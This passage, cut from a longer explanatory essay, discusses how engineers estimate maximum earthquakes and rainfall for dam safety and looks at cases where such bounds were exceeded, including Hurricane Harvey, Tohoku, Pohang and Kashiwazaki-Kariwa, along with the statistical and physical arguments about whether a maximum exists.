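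Geologists can also underestimate rupture length. In 53 earthquakes for which Wells and Coppersmith had both measurements, the surface rupture was on average about 75 percent as long as the underground rupture. The gap narrows for larger earthquakes, so it matters less for an MCE on a major fault than for a moderate earthquake.

Wells and Coppersmith's regressions leave out subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. The largest earthquakes happen there, including those off Sumatra in 2004 and off Tohoku, Japan, in 2011. Researchers have since fitted similar formulas to newer data, and in one set of results, the width of ruptures on strike-slip faults, where the two sides move past each other horizontally, stopped increasing above about magnitude 7. This makes physical sense because rock deep in the crust is hot enough to deform slowly instead of breaking. Once a rupture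 on such a fault has reached that depth, it can grow only by becoming longer or slipping farther.

### A limit on magnitude is not a limit on shaking

Even if an engineer knew the largest possible magnitude exactly, the shaking at the dam would remain uncertain, because two earthquakes of the same magnitude at the same distance can shake a site very differently.

Engineers estimate the shaking with ground-motion models, which are formulas fitted to recordings of past earthquakes. The inputs are typically the magnitude, the distance to the fault, the type of fault and whether the site is on rock or soil. A common output is the peak ground acceleration, expressed as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. According to ICOLD, most models describe the source with only one or two numbers and the path to the site with only one. They leave out much that affects the shaking, such as the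 geological structures along the path and, often, the direction in which the rupture travels. These omitted effects appear as scatter around the model's prediction.

A ground-motion model therefore gives a distribution, which modelers usually treat as a bell curve in the logarithm of the acceleration. Suppose that for a particular magnitude and distance the median is 0.40 g and the standard deviation is 0.6 in natural logarithms. Each standard deviation then multiplies the shaking by e^0.6, or about 1.82:

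| Standard deviations above the median | Peak acceleration | Share of such earthquakes that would shake the site harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 g | 50% |
| 1 (the 84th percentile) | 0.73 g | 16% |
| 2 | 1.33 g | 2.3% |
| 3 | 2.42 g | 0.1% |

All four rows describe the same earthquake at the same distance. The table could continue indefinitely, because a bell curve has no upper end. Rock and soil probably can't transmit unlimited shaking, but that limit would have to come from a separate physical argument, not from the maximum magnitude.

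Engineers must therefore choose a percentile. For dams whose failure would be a disaster, they often use the 84th, so about 16 percent of earthquakes of the "maximum" size at that distance would produce stronger shaking than the design value. In 1985 the National Academies found that combining all the uncertainties could put the value one standard deviation above the mean at almost twice the mean, which is close to the ratio of 0.73 g to 0.40 g.

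The 84th percentile is one standard deviation above the middle of a bell curve, and there is no seismological reason to choose it in particular. Fraser (2002) describes how California's dam safety agency adopted formulas that give the shaking at both the 50th and the 84th percentile. *Evaluation of Earthquake Ground Motions* (Idriss, Archuleta and Abrahamson, 2018), guidelines for the federal agency that regulates American hydropower dams, covers the choice of percentile and the estimate of maximum magnitude in separate appendices.

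The duration of shaking matters as well as the peak acceleration. An embankment dam may survive a few strong jolts but fail if the shaking continues, because repeated cycles raise the water pressure between grains of soil until the soil loses its strength, a process called liquefaction. Near a fault, the duration depends mainly on the length of the rupture. The two-segment earthquake in the example could therefore be considerably more dangerous to an earth dam than the one-segment earthquake, even if the peak acceleration were the same. ICOLD recommends testing a design against several recordings, because no single one can represent a given level of shaking.

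### The ICOLD criteria

ICOLD lets owners negotiate the operating basis earthquake (OBE), which it treats as an economic criterion, but not the safety evaluation earthquake (SEE), which it treats as a safety criterion. Owners can set the OBE above the suggested 145-year level if they want to avoid a long shutdown, or below it if they accept the risk of repairs.

The SEE requirements also apply to the spillway gates and the bottom outlet, a low-level opening for draining the reservoir. Both must still work after the earthquake, because operators may need to lower the water behind a cracked dam. Wieland, who chaired the ICOLD committee that wrote the guidelines, adds in *Seismic Design and Performance Criteria for Large Storage Dams* that the damaged structure should still be able to pass a 200-year flood.

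For each way of deriving the SEE, from the MCE or from a probabilistic analysis, ICOLD sets a standard according to how much harm a failure would do:

| Consequences of failure | Percentile of shaking from the MCE | Longest return period required in a probabilistic analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme or high | 84th | 10,000 years |
| Moderate | 50th to 84th | 3,000 years |
| Low | 50th | 1,000 years |

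An owner can't negotiate the SEE, but it still depends on how the country classifies the dam. ICOLD leaves each country to weigh the social and economic consequences. Wieland warns that classifications can differ greatly, which directly affects the design.

The two methods can also give quite different results for the same dam. ICOLD says that 10,000-year shaking may be weaker or stronger than the shaking from the MCE. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that only one fault threatens the dam, that it produces only MCE-sized earthquakes, and that the shaking follows the distribution above. The 84th percentile is then always 0.73 g, however often the fault breaks. The 10,000-year shaking depends strongly on how often it breaks:

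| Average time between MCEs | Average time between shaking above 0.73 g | 10,000-year shaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 years | about 950 years | 1.47 g |
| 1,000 years | about 6,300 years | 0.86 g |
| 5,000 years | about 31,500 years | 0.40 g |

For example, if an MCE occurs every 1,000 years and about 16 percent of MCEs produce shaking above 0.73 g, shaking that strong occurs about once in 6,300 years. The methods agree when the MCE recurs about every 1,600 years. If it recurs more often, the 10,000-year shaking is stronger than 0.73 g. A real probabilistic analysis would also include smaller earthquakes and other faults, which would raise the 10,000-year values somewhat.

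The 150-year interval is realistic for some places. In 1985 the National Academies gave it as the approximate time between earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more on the southern San Andreas Fault. At a dam beside such a fault, shaking could exceed a "maximum" based on the 84th percentile about once every thousand years.

This casts doubt on ICOLD's suggestion that the deterministic method may suit places with frequent earthquakes on well-known faults, such as those near plate boundaries. Engineers can define the MCE most reliably in those places, which is a good reason to use the method, but faults there also get the most chances to produce shaking above the 84th percentile. However, the 1.47 g in the table comes from more than two standard deviations above the median, where few recordings support the bell curve.

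Wieland recommends that engineers calculate both values and design for the larger one. Australian guidelines do the same for dams with the most severe consequences of failure, according to FEMA's *Seismic Loading and Performance Criteria for Design and Evaluation of Dams* (2023), which compares the rules in several countries. The traditional Canadian standard for such dams is either the MCE or the 10,000-year shaking, and it doesn't require engineers to use the larger. In the 150-year example, an engineer who could choose either value could design for half as much shaking as the larger value would require.

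For high-hazard dams, the 1985 National Academies committee recommended setting the SEE equal to the MCE, calculated from known faults wherever possible. It acknowledged that the method relied partly on "subjective evaluation", but thought it gave an appropriate level of caution. The committee saw little reason to be more lenient about earthquakes than about floods, because an earthquake can break a dam when there is no flood, and the dam's failure then causes all of the flooding.

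### The assumed conditions

Whether a dam can withstand the SEE depends on the conditions assumed in the analysis, and one of the most important is the reservoir level. A fuller reservoir saturates more of an earth dam, leaves less room for the crest to settle before water runs over it, and releases more water if the dam fails. The National Academies recommended assuming that the reservoir is at its normal full level. FEMA points out that some guidance from the US Army Corps of Engineers uses the level that the water exceeds half the time, so the reservoir could be fuller than assumed when an earthquake strikes. The National Academies committee did not require a dam to withstand its largest earthquake and largest flood together. This is easier to defend than the Corps's assumption because both events are rare.

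Filling a large reservoir can also trigger an earthquake on a fault that was already under stress. ICOLD counts only six generally accepted cases above magnitude 5.7, the largest at 6.3. It holds that the SEE should always be at least as strong as any shaking the reservoir could trigger. It reasons that a reservoir may only bring forward an earthquake that would have happened anyway. If so, a correct MCE already covers that earthquake, provided geologists have found the fault.

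Meeting the SEE doesn't mean the dam will be usable afterward. FEMA notes that both the Upper and Lower San Fernando dams in California had to be taken out of service permanently after an earthquake. The OBE is supposed to prevent this kind of loss. But the 144-year shaking is negligible at Portland and Memphis, even though much larger earthquakes threaten both cities. Japan's draft guidelines are stricter. They require that the dam still hold water, and that the damage be repairable, even after the strongest shaking conceivable at the site.

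### Physics and judgment

The physical quantities in the MCE calculation are the stiffness of the rock and the dimensions of the fault, and moderate errors in them change the magnitude only slightly. If the stiffness were 10 percent higher than assumed, the magnitude in the example would rise by less than 0.03. If the fault broke to a depth of 20 km instead of 15, the magnitude would rise by about 0.08. Slip is less certain, because engineers have no separate physical limit for it and infer it from past earthquakes.

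The judgments have larger effects. Deciding that two segments can break together raises the magnitude from 7.4 to 7.7, and geologists may have evidence of only a few past ruptures to base that decision on. Moving from the median to the 84th percentile raises the design shaking by 82 percent for the same earthquake. A fault's dimensions can therefore limit the area that breaks only after someone has decided where the rupture must stop. Someone must also decide how much of the remaining scatter in the shaking the dam should be built to withstand.

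## When have the estimates been exceeded, and what had gone wrong?

Since 2004, storms and earthquakes have exceeded several upper bounds that scientists had calculated or engineers had designed for. The excesses ranged from about 2 percent, for rain in Texas, to a factor of about 1,000, for an earthquake in South Korea. Of these bounds, American dam designers use only the one for Texas. But the people who set the others reasoned in much the same way, estimating the largest event they needed to consider from something they could measure, such as the age of a tectonic plate or a volume of water.

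### Hurricane Harvey

Hurricane Harvey reached Texas in August 2017 and stayed near Houston for days. It dropped an average of 612 mm of rain over 50,000 square kilometers, by far the most over an area that size in the contiguous United States since at least 1949, according to NCICS, a climate research institute in North Carolina. One place near Nederland got about 1,540 mm (more than 60 inches).

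The bound in this case was the PMP in the federal estimates of 1978. Kao, DeNeale and Watson, in *Hurricane Harvey Highlights the Challenge of Estimating Probable Maximum Precipitation*, compared it with rainfall maps made from radar and rain gauges. They searched the maps with ellipses of many shapes and orientations to find the heaviest average rain over areas of different sizes. Harvey exceeded the PMP for 72 hours over two of them:

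| Area | Harvey | PMP | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 square miles | 805 mm | 780 mm | 3.2% |
| 10,000 square miles | 686 mm | 673 mm | 1.9% |

These margins are small, and the rainfall maps could easily be wrong by a few percent. But the comparison favors the PMP, because it uses Harvey's rainfall without moisture maximization. If the air could have held 10 percent more moisture, the standard method would raise Harvey's 805 mm to about 885 mm, 14 percent above the 1978 value.

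An excess somewhere in the country is also less surprising than an excess at one particular dam, because there are many places where it could happen. Kao and colleagues quote a return period for PMP of 100,000 to 1 billion years, and the National Academies' 1985 committee put the lower end at 10,000 years. Suppose that the eastern United States contains 100 areas of this size whose extreme storms are independent, and that each has 70 years of records. The chance of at least one excess is then:

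| Return period of PMP at each place | Chance of an excess somewhere in 70 years |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 years | 50% |
| 100,000 years | 7% |
| 1 billion years | 0.0007% |

This calculation is rough, but it makes the billion-year figure very hard to believe for large storms near the Gulf Coast. It is also evidence against the idea that PMP is a physical limit, because the chance of exceeding a true limit is zero.

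The estimates wrongly assumed that the storm catalog already contained a storm close to the greatest strength possible. Harvey was unusual mainly because it stayed in one place for so long. The National Academies cite research that attributes the extreme rainfall totals to how long deep tropical moisture coincided with large-scale lifting of the air. Harvey was probably not the limit either. In another study they cite, researchers estimated that the heaviest totals would have been much larger if the storm had moved as slowly as some earlier forecasts predicted.

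The maximum moisture may also be out of date. In the journal article *Hurricane Harvey highlights* (2019), Kao and colleagues found that each year's highest dew points and moisture levels have risen along the Gulf Coast since 1949. A rising trend makes an old estimate too low even if it was right when engineers calculated it. The trend alone does not show how much of Harvey's rain was due to warming.

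Kao and colleagues concluded that engineers should not consider PMP overly conservative. That conclusion is fair for large areas near the Gulf, but Harvey is weaker evidence about small catchments, where short thunderstorms usually determine the PMP.

Meteorologists have changed PMP estimates by far more than Harvey exceeded them, raising them by as much as 30 percent in the East and cutting them by an average of 62 percent in one mountain region of the West. After a 62 percent cut, a storm with half the rainfall of the old PMP would exceed the new one by about 30 percent. Finding out that an estimate is too low is much easier than finding out that it is too high, because one big storm can prove it too low, but decades without one prove very little about whether it is too high.

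### Sumatra and Tohoku

In 1980 the seismologists Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori compared the largest known earthquakes at different subduction zones. Magnitude 9 earthquakes had occurred only where the sinking plate was less than 80 million years old and moving faster than 50 mm a year.

This pattern seemed to have a good physical explanation, which *The Size of the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake Need Not Have Been a Surprise* (Stein and Okal, 2011) describes. Ocean floor cools and becomes denser as it ages, so a young plate is more buoyant and resists sinking. Faster motion should also increase the friction between the plates. Seismologists assumed that plates gripping each other more strongly would produce larger earthquakes when they slipped. They could therefore predict the maximum magnitude at a trench from the age and speed of the plate.

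The model gave a maximum of about magnitude 8 for the trench off Sumatra. On December 26, 2004, an earthquake of magnitude 9.3 struck there and caused the Indian Ocean tsunami. Its seismic moment was about 90 times that of a magnitude 8 earthquake.

Stein and Okal then repeated the 1980 analysis with newer data. Satellite positioning had given better plate speeds, and geologists had worked out the sizes of some older earthquakes, such as one that struck the Pacific Northwest in 1700. Seismologists had also realized that the largest earthquake at a trench does not always involve one plate thrusting over the other. With these changes, the correlation disappeared.

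Ruff and Kanamori's pattern depended on the largest known earthquake at each trench being about the largest possible there. But seismometers date only from the 1880s, and magnitude 9 earthquakes occur less than once a decade worldwide. Stein and Okal calculated from plate motion that earthquakes like the one in 2004 occur off Sumatra about every 500 years. If such an earthquake has a 1 in 500 chance of occurring each year, the chance that a 120-year record contains none is (1 − 1/500)^120, or about 79 percent. So most trenches that can produce magnitude 9 earthquakes at this rate would have seemed incapable of them.

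Seismologists had also seen only short ruptures off Sumatra, each breaking a small part of the trench. In 2004 several segments broke together. The magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960, the largest ever recorded by instruments, had also broken several segments and was much bigger than is typical for that trench. Seismologists therefore knew that several segments could break together, but the model could not represent it.

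The same mistake had worse consequences in Japan. Planners expected earthquakes of about magnitude 8 off Tohoku, the northeastern part of the main island. A magnitude 9 earthquake makes a much bigger tsunami, because the fault slips farther and the water's greatest height on land is typically about twice the slip. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake sent water over 10-meter seawalls and crippled the nuclear reactors at Fukushima.

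Some evidence of the danger existed before 2011. Geologists had found deposits from a large tsunami in the year 869, and satellite positioning showed that strain was building up faster than many seismologists had assumed. On the Kuril trench, just to the north, known earthquakes accounted for only about a third of the plates' movement. Seismologists had assumed that the plates slid without causing earthquakes for the rest, until researchers found deposits from much larger earthquakes. The measured plate movement was a physical constraint, but it was consistent with both explanations, and seismologists had chosen the less dangerous one.

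The 2004 Sumatra earthquake had disproved the model more than six years before the Tohoku earthquake. Stein and Okal think that the new ideas were still too recent to be fully appreciated, and that hazard planning takes a long time to catch up with research. The published maximum an engineer relies on may therefore be wrong either because the science is wrong or because planners have not yet caught up with it.

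### Pohang

When companies pump liquid underground, the pressure can cause earthquakes. McGarr (2014), in *Maximum magnitude earthquakes induced by fluid injection*, proposed a limit on their seismic moment, M0:

Maximum M0 = G × ΔV

Here G is the stiffness of the rock (μ in the earlier formula) and ΔV is the volume of liquid injected. The limit is plausible because seismic moment divided by stiffness equals the rupture area times the average slip, which is also a volume. Roughly speaking, the earthquakes can release no more deformation than the injected liquid caused in the rock.

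McGarr's bound is the closest in this section to a purely physical argument for a limit. An operator can measure the injected volume exactly and choose its size. McGarr derived the limit by assuming that the rock is brittle and saturated, that small earthquakes outnumber large ones in the usual proportion, and that the earthquakes stay within the region the injection has weakened. All the case histories he had were consistent with the limit, but he warned against treating it as an absolute physical limit because the analysis was uncertain.

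The geophysicist William Ellsworth says in Stanford's *Lessons from Pohang* that many geothermal, oil and gas projects have used the idea that limiting the volume of injected fluid limits the earthquakes. The idea failed at one project near Pohang, a South Korean city of about 500,000 people. The operator pumped water into two wells more than 4 km deep to open fractures in hot rock. It planned to circulate water through the fractures and use the heat to generate electricity.

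McGarr and Majer (2023), in *The 2017 Pohang, South Korea, Mw 5.4 main shock*, put the average injection rate at about 10 cubic meters a day over about 600 days, or roughly 6,000 cubic meters in total. With a stiffness of 3 × 10^10 pascals, the limit is:

3 × 10^10 × 6,000 = 1.8 × 10^14 N·m

This corresponds to magnitude 3.5. McGarr's limit for the combined moment of all the earthquakes is twice as large, which would be magnitude 3.7 if one earthquake released all of it.

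On November 15, 2017, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck Pohang, injuring dozens of people and forcing more than 1,700 into emergency housing. Its seismic moment was about 2 × 10^17 N·m, or 1,100 times the limit for a single earthquake. The rupture area times the slip comes to almost 7 million cubic meters, whereas the volume injected was about 6,000 cubic meters.

Ellsworth, Giardini and colleagues (2019), in *Triggering of the Pohang, Korea, Earthquake (Mw 5.5)*, concluded that water from one well had activated an unmapped fault. Tectonic forces had already strained the fault, so the water needed only to reduce the friction that kept it from slipping. Shapiro, Kim and Ree (2021), in *Magnitude and nucleation time of the 2017 Pohang Earthquake*, write that limits of this kind rest on the faulty premise that the injected liquid is the only source of strain, and so leave out the strain that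 was already there.

McGarr and Majer reject the claim that Pohang is a counterexample to the limit. They distinguish induced earthquakes, which stay within the rock that the injection has affected, from triggered ones, which start there but run beyond it and release natural strain. The limit was meant only for induced earthquakes. Until early November 2017, the earthquakes at Pohang stayed within the limit. McGarr and Majer think the main earthquake was either triggered or entirely natural, and point out that a natural earthquake of similar size had struck about 40 km away on the same fault system 14 months earlier. They acknowledge that nearly all other published studies attribute the main earthquake to the injection.

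They are right about what the 2014 derivation assumed, and they have evidence besides the earthquake's size. According to Shapiro and colleagues, the injections had affected a volume of rock about 1 km across, but the aftershocks covered a zone 11 km long. But this defense makes the limit much less useful. People in Pohang needed a limit on any earthquake the project could set off. The operator could have applied McGarr's limit in advance only by knowing that no rupture would leave the weakened rock, which would have required knowing about the fault.

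The earlier agreement between the limit and the case histories may have another explanation. *Induced earthquake magnitudes are as large as (statistically) expected* finds that the largest earthquakes at injection sites are about as large as the ordinary statistics of natural earthquakes would predict with no upper limit. At each site, the largest magnitude rises with the logarithm of the number of earthquakes. Sites with more injection usually have more earthquakes, and so more chances of a large one. The largest earthquake would therefore grow with the volume of liquid injected even if the volume did not limit it.

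### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear power plant on Japan's west coast was the largest in the world in 2007, with seven reactors. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed it for a peak acceleration of 450 gal at the surface of the bedrock. (One gal is 0.01 m/s², so 450 gal is about 0.46 g.)

On July 16, 2007, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck about 16 km from TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant. TEPCO's *A Report on Analysis of Seismic Observation Data* (2008) estimated from instrument records that the bedrock under Unit 1 had reached 1,699 gal, or 3.8 times the design value. Both the accelerations and the design values were lower at the base of the reactor buildings, where JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, listed 680 gal against a design value of 273 for Unit 1, and 606 against 167 for Unit 2.

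The magnitude was not extraordinary. The problem was mainly in the step from magnitude to shaking. TEPCO found that the shaking was about four times what a standard ground-motion formula predicted for Units 1 to 4, and about twice for Units 5 to 7. It attributed the difference to three effects:

| Effect | Units 1–4 | Units 5–7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The earthquake produced stronger shaking than average for its size | about 1.5 times | about 1.5 times |
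| Thick, sloping layers of sediment deep underground amplified the waves | 1.5 to 2 times | 1.5 to 2 times |
| An old fold in the rock beneath the plant focused them | about 2 times | none |

With the lower value for the sediment, the effects multiply to 4.5 and 2.25, close to what TEPCO observed.

The estimate failed because it assumed that a formula for average conditions was good enough for this site. The sediment and the fold are permanent and will amplify the shaking again, so shaking like that of 2007 is more likely here than the earlier example of a ground-motion model would suggest. In that example, where the standard deviation was 0.6, shaking at four times the median would occur in only about 1 percent of earthquakes. When TEPCO went back to its older recordings, it found that earthquakes under the sea had usually shaken Unit 1 about twice as hard as Unit 5.

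The formulas also had a more general problem, a lack of recordings from close to earthquakes. The IAEA's *Preliminary Findings and Lessons Learned from the 16 July 2007 Earthquake* (2007), a report by experts from the UN's nuclear agency, explains that there had been few until about ten years earlier, so engineers had to extrapolate from recordings made farther away. The newer recordings generally showed stronger shaking than the old formulas predicted. The IAEA team also suspected that TEPCO had underestimated the maximum magnitudes of nearby faults. According to *Why Worry*, shaking had also exceeded the design criteria at two other Japanese nuclear plants, Onagawa in 2005 and Shika in March 2007. Three cases in two years suggest that the problem lay in the method as well as in the geology of one site.

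TEPCO raised the design value to 2,280 gal for Units 1 to 4 and 1,156 gal for the other units. Part of the increase came from more cautious assumptions about the faults. TEPCO's engineers treated one offshore fault as 34 km long, although their survey had measured it at 27 km, and they assumed that three faults on land would break together in an earthquake of magnitude 8.1.

The plant still survived, and its running reactors shut down automatically. The IAEA team found no visible significant damage to the safety equipment, although a transformer caught fire and very small amounts of radioactive material escaped. The team thought that cautious choices at other stages of the design had probably compensated for the low estimate of the shaking. For example, Japanese rules often required the buildings to be stronger than the earthquake calculation alone would have. On the floors with instruments,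 the recorded accelerations differed little from those the designers had planned for.

### Dams in large earthquakes

Dams have also withstood very strong earthquakes better than the errors in these estimates might suggest. The 2008 magnitude 8 Wenchuan earthquake in China damaged 1,803 dams and reservoirs, but none of the dams failed, according to ICOLD. Four of the damaged dams were more than 100 meters high.

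This is encouraging, but it is a weaker test than the number of dams suggests. Most of the damaged dams were small, and of the major dams in the region, only Zipingpu and Shapai were fairly close to the parts of the fault that broke, according to Water Power Magazine's *Lessons learnt from the Wenchuan earthquake*. In *Seismic damage and behavior analysis of earth dams*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2014) counted 2,666 damaged earth dams and judged that 69 had been at risk of breaking. ICOLD also notes that in several earlier earthquakes the dams were far from the source or the reservoirs were low.

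The 2011 Tohoku earthquake destroyed Fujinuma, an 18.5-meter-high earth dam in Fukushima Prefecture, and the flood killed eight people. ICOLD counts any dam above 15 meters as large, so Fujinuma was a large dam by its definition. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, nobody had previously died because an earthquake made a large storage dam fail.

Fujinuma is poor evidence against maximum earthquake estimates, though, because its builders had not designed it to withstand one. They finished it in 1949, before Japan had national standards for dams. *Fujinuma Dam (Japan, 2011)* describes loose sand in the upper part of the embankment and a foundation that still contained logs and a tree stump. The reservoir was nearly full. Nearby instruments recorded unexceptional peak accelerations of 0.32 and 0.34 g, but the strong shaking lasted about 100 seconds. It probably made the upstream slope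 slide, which lowered the crest until water ran over it and washed the dam away.

Engineers inspected more than 400 other dams in the three weeks after the earthquake, and these had generally performed well, according to *The 2011 Tohoku earthquake and dams* (Matsumoto, Sasaki and Ohmachi, 2012). Small farm dams fared worse. Fukushima Prefecture's *Review of the Cause of Fujinuma-ike Failure* (2012) reported that the earthquake damaged about 750 other small dams and irrigation ponds in the prefecture.

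A dam can also fail in a way that its design load does not cover. In 1999 an earthquake in Taiwan wrecked the Shih-Kang weir, a concrete dam built across an active fault. ICOLD describes it as the only concrete dam that has failed catastrophically in an earthquake. The ground on the two sides of the fault moved apart, and designing for the maximum shaking, however high the estimate, would not have protected the weir from that movement.

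Floods much smaller than the probable maximum can also destroy dams. The Edenville Dam in Michigan failed in May 2020 after heavy rain that was far below the PMP. Regulators had worried for years that its spillways were too small for the probable maximum flood, but the water never ran over the top. The forensic team concluded that loose, wet sand in the embankment suddenly lost its strength as the lake rose above its usual level. A larger spillway might have kept the lake lower, but the embankment failed under a load it should have withstood easily. Showing that a dam is safe therefore requires evidence of its strength as well as a correct upper bound on the load.

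### Causes of the errors

The bounds failed for five main reasons, and some of them failed for more than one. In most cases, evidence of the problem existed beforehand:

| Cause | Where it mattered | Earlier evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records were too short to include the largest events | Sumatra, Tohoku, probably Harvey | Plate movements and old tsunami deposits |
| The argument left out a mechanism | Natural strain at Pohang, the folded rock at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | A recent natural earthquake near Pohang, older recordings at the plant |
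| Fault segments broke together | Sumatra | The 1960 earthquake in Chile |
| Factors treated as independent were linked | Moisture and updraft speed in short storms | The 1947 storm at Holt, Missouri |
| The climate changed | Maximum moisture on the Gulf Coast | Rising dew points since 1949 |

Longer records would help most with the first cause. They would help less with a missing mechanism, because the bound may fit every observation until that mechanism takes effect. Each injection project that stayed within McGarr's limit made the limit look more reliable, but none could show what would happen when the water reached a fault already close to slipping.

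## Can physics or records show that a maximum exists?

A storm or earthquake that exceeds an estimated maximum proves only that the estimate was too low, so the failures since 2004 don't settle whether a maximum exists. Scientists have looked for one by checking whether the largest recorded values level off, and by deriving a limit from something they can measure separately, such as the strength of rock. The two methods can give very different answers for the same place.

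### The shape of the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data. Suppose that a hydrologist takes the heaviest one-day rainfall from each year of a record. If the largest of many observations follows any stable distribution as the number of observations grows, that distribution must be the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

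F(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

- F(z) is the probability that the year's largest value is no greater than z.
- μ, the location, moves the whole distribution up or down.
- σ, the scale, stretches or shrinks it.
- ξ, the shape, determines how the largest values behave.

If ξ is negative, the expression in square brackets reaches zero at z = μ − σ/ξ, and no larger value is possible. If ξ is zero, the distribution has no upper bound, but very large values quickly become rare. If ξ is positive, there is also no bound, and very large values are much more common. (Some hydrologists write the formula with the opposite sign for ξ.)

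The depth with an annual exceedance probability of p is:

z = μ − (σ/ξ) × {1 − [−ln(1 − p)]^(−ξ)}

For a site where μ is 100 mm and σ is 30 mm, the results are:

| ξ | 100-year depth | 10,000-year depth | 1,000,000-year depth | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 175 mm | 194 mm | 198 mm | 200 mm |
| −0.1 | 211 mm | 281 mm | 325 mm | 400 mm |
| −0.05 | 223 mm | 321 mm | 399 mm | 700 mm |
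| 0 | 238 mm | 376 mm | 514 mm | none |
| +0.1 | 275 mm | 554 mm | 994 mm | none |

Changing ξ from −0.1 to −0.05 raises the 100-year depth by only 13 mm, but it raises the bound by 300 mm. At −0.01 the bound would be 3,100 mm.

A hydrologist would therefore need to know ξ very accurately, but ordinary records are far too short for that. When ξ is near zero, the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.07 for an estimate based on 100 years of data. If the best estimate is −0.05, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.09, so the same record is consistent with a bound of about 260 mm and with no bound at all. Distinguishing −0.05 from zero would take more than 700 years of data.

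Published estimates disagree. The National Academies found that many analyses of rain gauges give values of zero or more, and that more than 5,000 American flood records also suggest heavy, unbounded tails. But *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) cites an earlier study that found bounded tails for daily rainfall in most regions. *Modeling Multiday Extreme Precipitation Across Eastern Australia* (2024) reports negative values in some regions and leaves open whether they reflect a true limit or a lack of data.

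A record may also mix several kinds of storm or miss one entirely. If a gauge has recorded sixty years of thunderstorms and no hurricane, the fitted curve describes only thunderstorms. Simulations could supply more data. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) uses machine learning to imitate climate models and generate very large numbers of simulated years. This reduces the sampling error, but the results still depend on whether the model simulates the most violent storms correctly.

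The National Academies pointed out that even if ξ were known to be negative, the bound would seldom help a designer. When ξ is strongly negative, the bound is almost the same as a very rare depth. In the first row of the table, for example, the bound is 200 mm and the rare depth is 194 mm. When ξ is close to zero, the bound is far above anything a designer would use. Krakauer (2024), in *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution*, also warns that a new record may exceed the fitted bound, which means it had a probability of zero under the fitted curve, and proposes a modified distribution that avoids a hard upper limit.

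### Hershfield's fifteen standard deviations

Hydrologists often compensate for short records by pooling data from many rain gauges. David Hershfield, whose statistical method for PMP some engineers use instead of the storm-based one, did this on a very large scale. In 1961 he analyzed yearly maximum rainfall at 2,645 stations, about 90 percent of them in the United States. Together they had about 95,000 station-years of data. For each station, he calculated how many standard deviations the largest value was above the average yearly maximum:

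k = (largest value − mean) / standard deviation

The highest k at any station was 15, so Hershfield estimated the PMP at a site as:

PMP = mean + 15 × standard deviation

He later let k vary between 5 and 20, depending on the duration of the rain and the average yearly maximum.

*A probabilistic view of Hershfield's method for estimating probable maximum precipitation* (Koutsoyiannis, 1999) used Hershfield's published data to test whether 15 is an upper limit on k. If it were, the highest values of k should cluster just below 15, but they spread farther apart as they became rarer. Koutsoyiannis fitted a generalized extreme value distribution and found a shape parameter of +0.13, which implies no upper bound. Under that distribution, a k of 15 has a return period of about 60,000 years.

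Hershfield's data contain no value above 15, which is consistent with this result. If values above 15 have a return period of 60,000 years, there is about a 20 percent chance that 95,000 station-years contain none. The World Meteorological Organization's manual mentions values of 25 to 30 in the United States and Canada.

Koutsoyiannis also applied the method to a 136-year record from Athens. The average yearly maximum there was 47.9 mm, the standard deviation was 21.7 mm and the wettest day had 150.8 mm. Hershfield's later version of the method gives a k of 17.2 and a PMP of 424 mm. Koutsoyiannis proposed calling 424 mm the 60,000-year rainfall. A designer could still use the same number, but would know that a dam operating for 100 years has about a 0.17 percent chance of a day with more rain. Across 1,000 such dams with independent weather, a day that wet would occur at one of them about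 every 60 years.

The 60,000-year figure is rough. Koutsoyiannis treated all the stations as one population, even though their climates differ and neighboring gauges often record the same storm. When he simulated stations with varying shape parameters and used Hershfield's method of estimating the averages, the return period was between about 28,000 and 53,000 years.

Koutsoyiannis's formula for the shape parameter becomes negative, implying a limit on rainfall, where the average yearly maximum is above 373.5 mm. He suggested using zero there instead, because he saw no sufficient physical or empirical reason to accept a limit. Hershfield had only five data points for such wet places, which is hardly enough to settle the question. The reanalysis is good evidence that 15 standard deviations is not a maximum, but it can't rule out a higher one.

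### Plate motion and the Tohoku earthquake

Earthquake catalogs are also short, but seismologists can compare them with the movement of tectonic plates. *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts During the Tohoku Sequence* (Kagan and Jackson, 2012) makes this comparison for the part of Japan where the magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck in 2011.

Kagan and Jackson started from the Gutenberg–Richter relation, in which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step in magnitude. Each step also increases the seismic moment about 32 times, so the rare, large earthquakes account for most of the total moment. If the relation held at all magnitudes, that total would be infinite. The number of earthquakes must therefore fall faster above some size, which they call the corner magnitude. Earthquakes at the corner magnitude are about 2.7 times rarer than the simple relation predicts, but larger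 ones are still possible, so it isn't a strict maximum.

The statistical method estimates the corner magnitude by fitting a curve to the catalog. Between 1977 and 2010, the area had 109 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more. The largest was about 7.7, and the fitted corner magnitude was slightly higher, at 7.8.

The physical method relies on moment conservation, which means that over a long period, earthquakes have to release the strain that the plates build up, except for any released by quiet sliding. Seismologists estimate how much seismic moment builds up each year by multiplying the stiffness of the rock by the area of the fault and the speed of the plates. They then find the corner magnitude at which earthquakes would release moment at that rate. For the Tohoku area, the corner magnitude was 9.3.

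Adding the 2011 earthquake to the catalog changed one of these estimates drastically:

| Method | Corner magnitude before the earthquake | Corner magnitude after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit to the catalog | 7.8 | 10.97 |
| Moment conservation | 9.3 | 9.3 |

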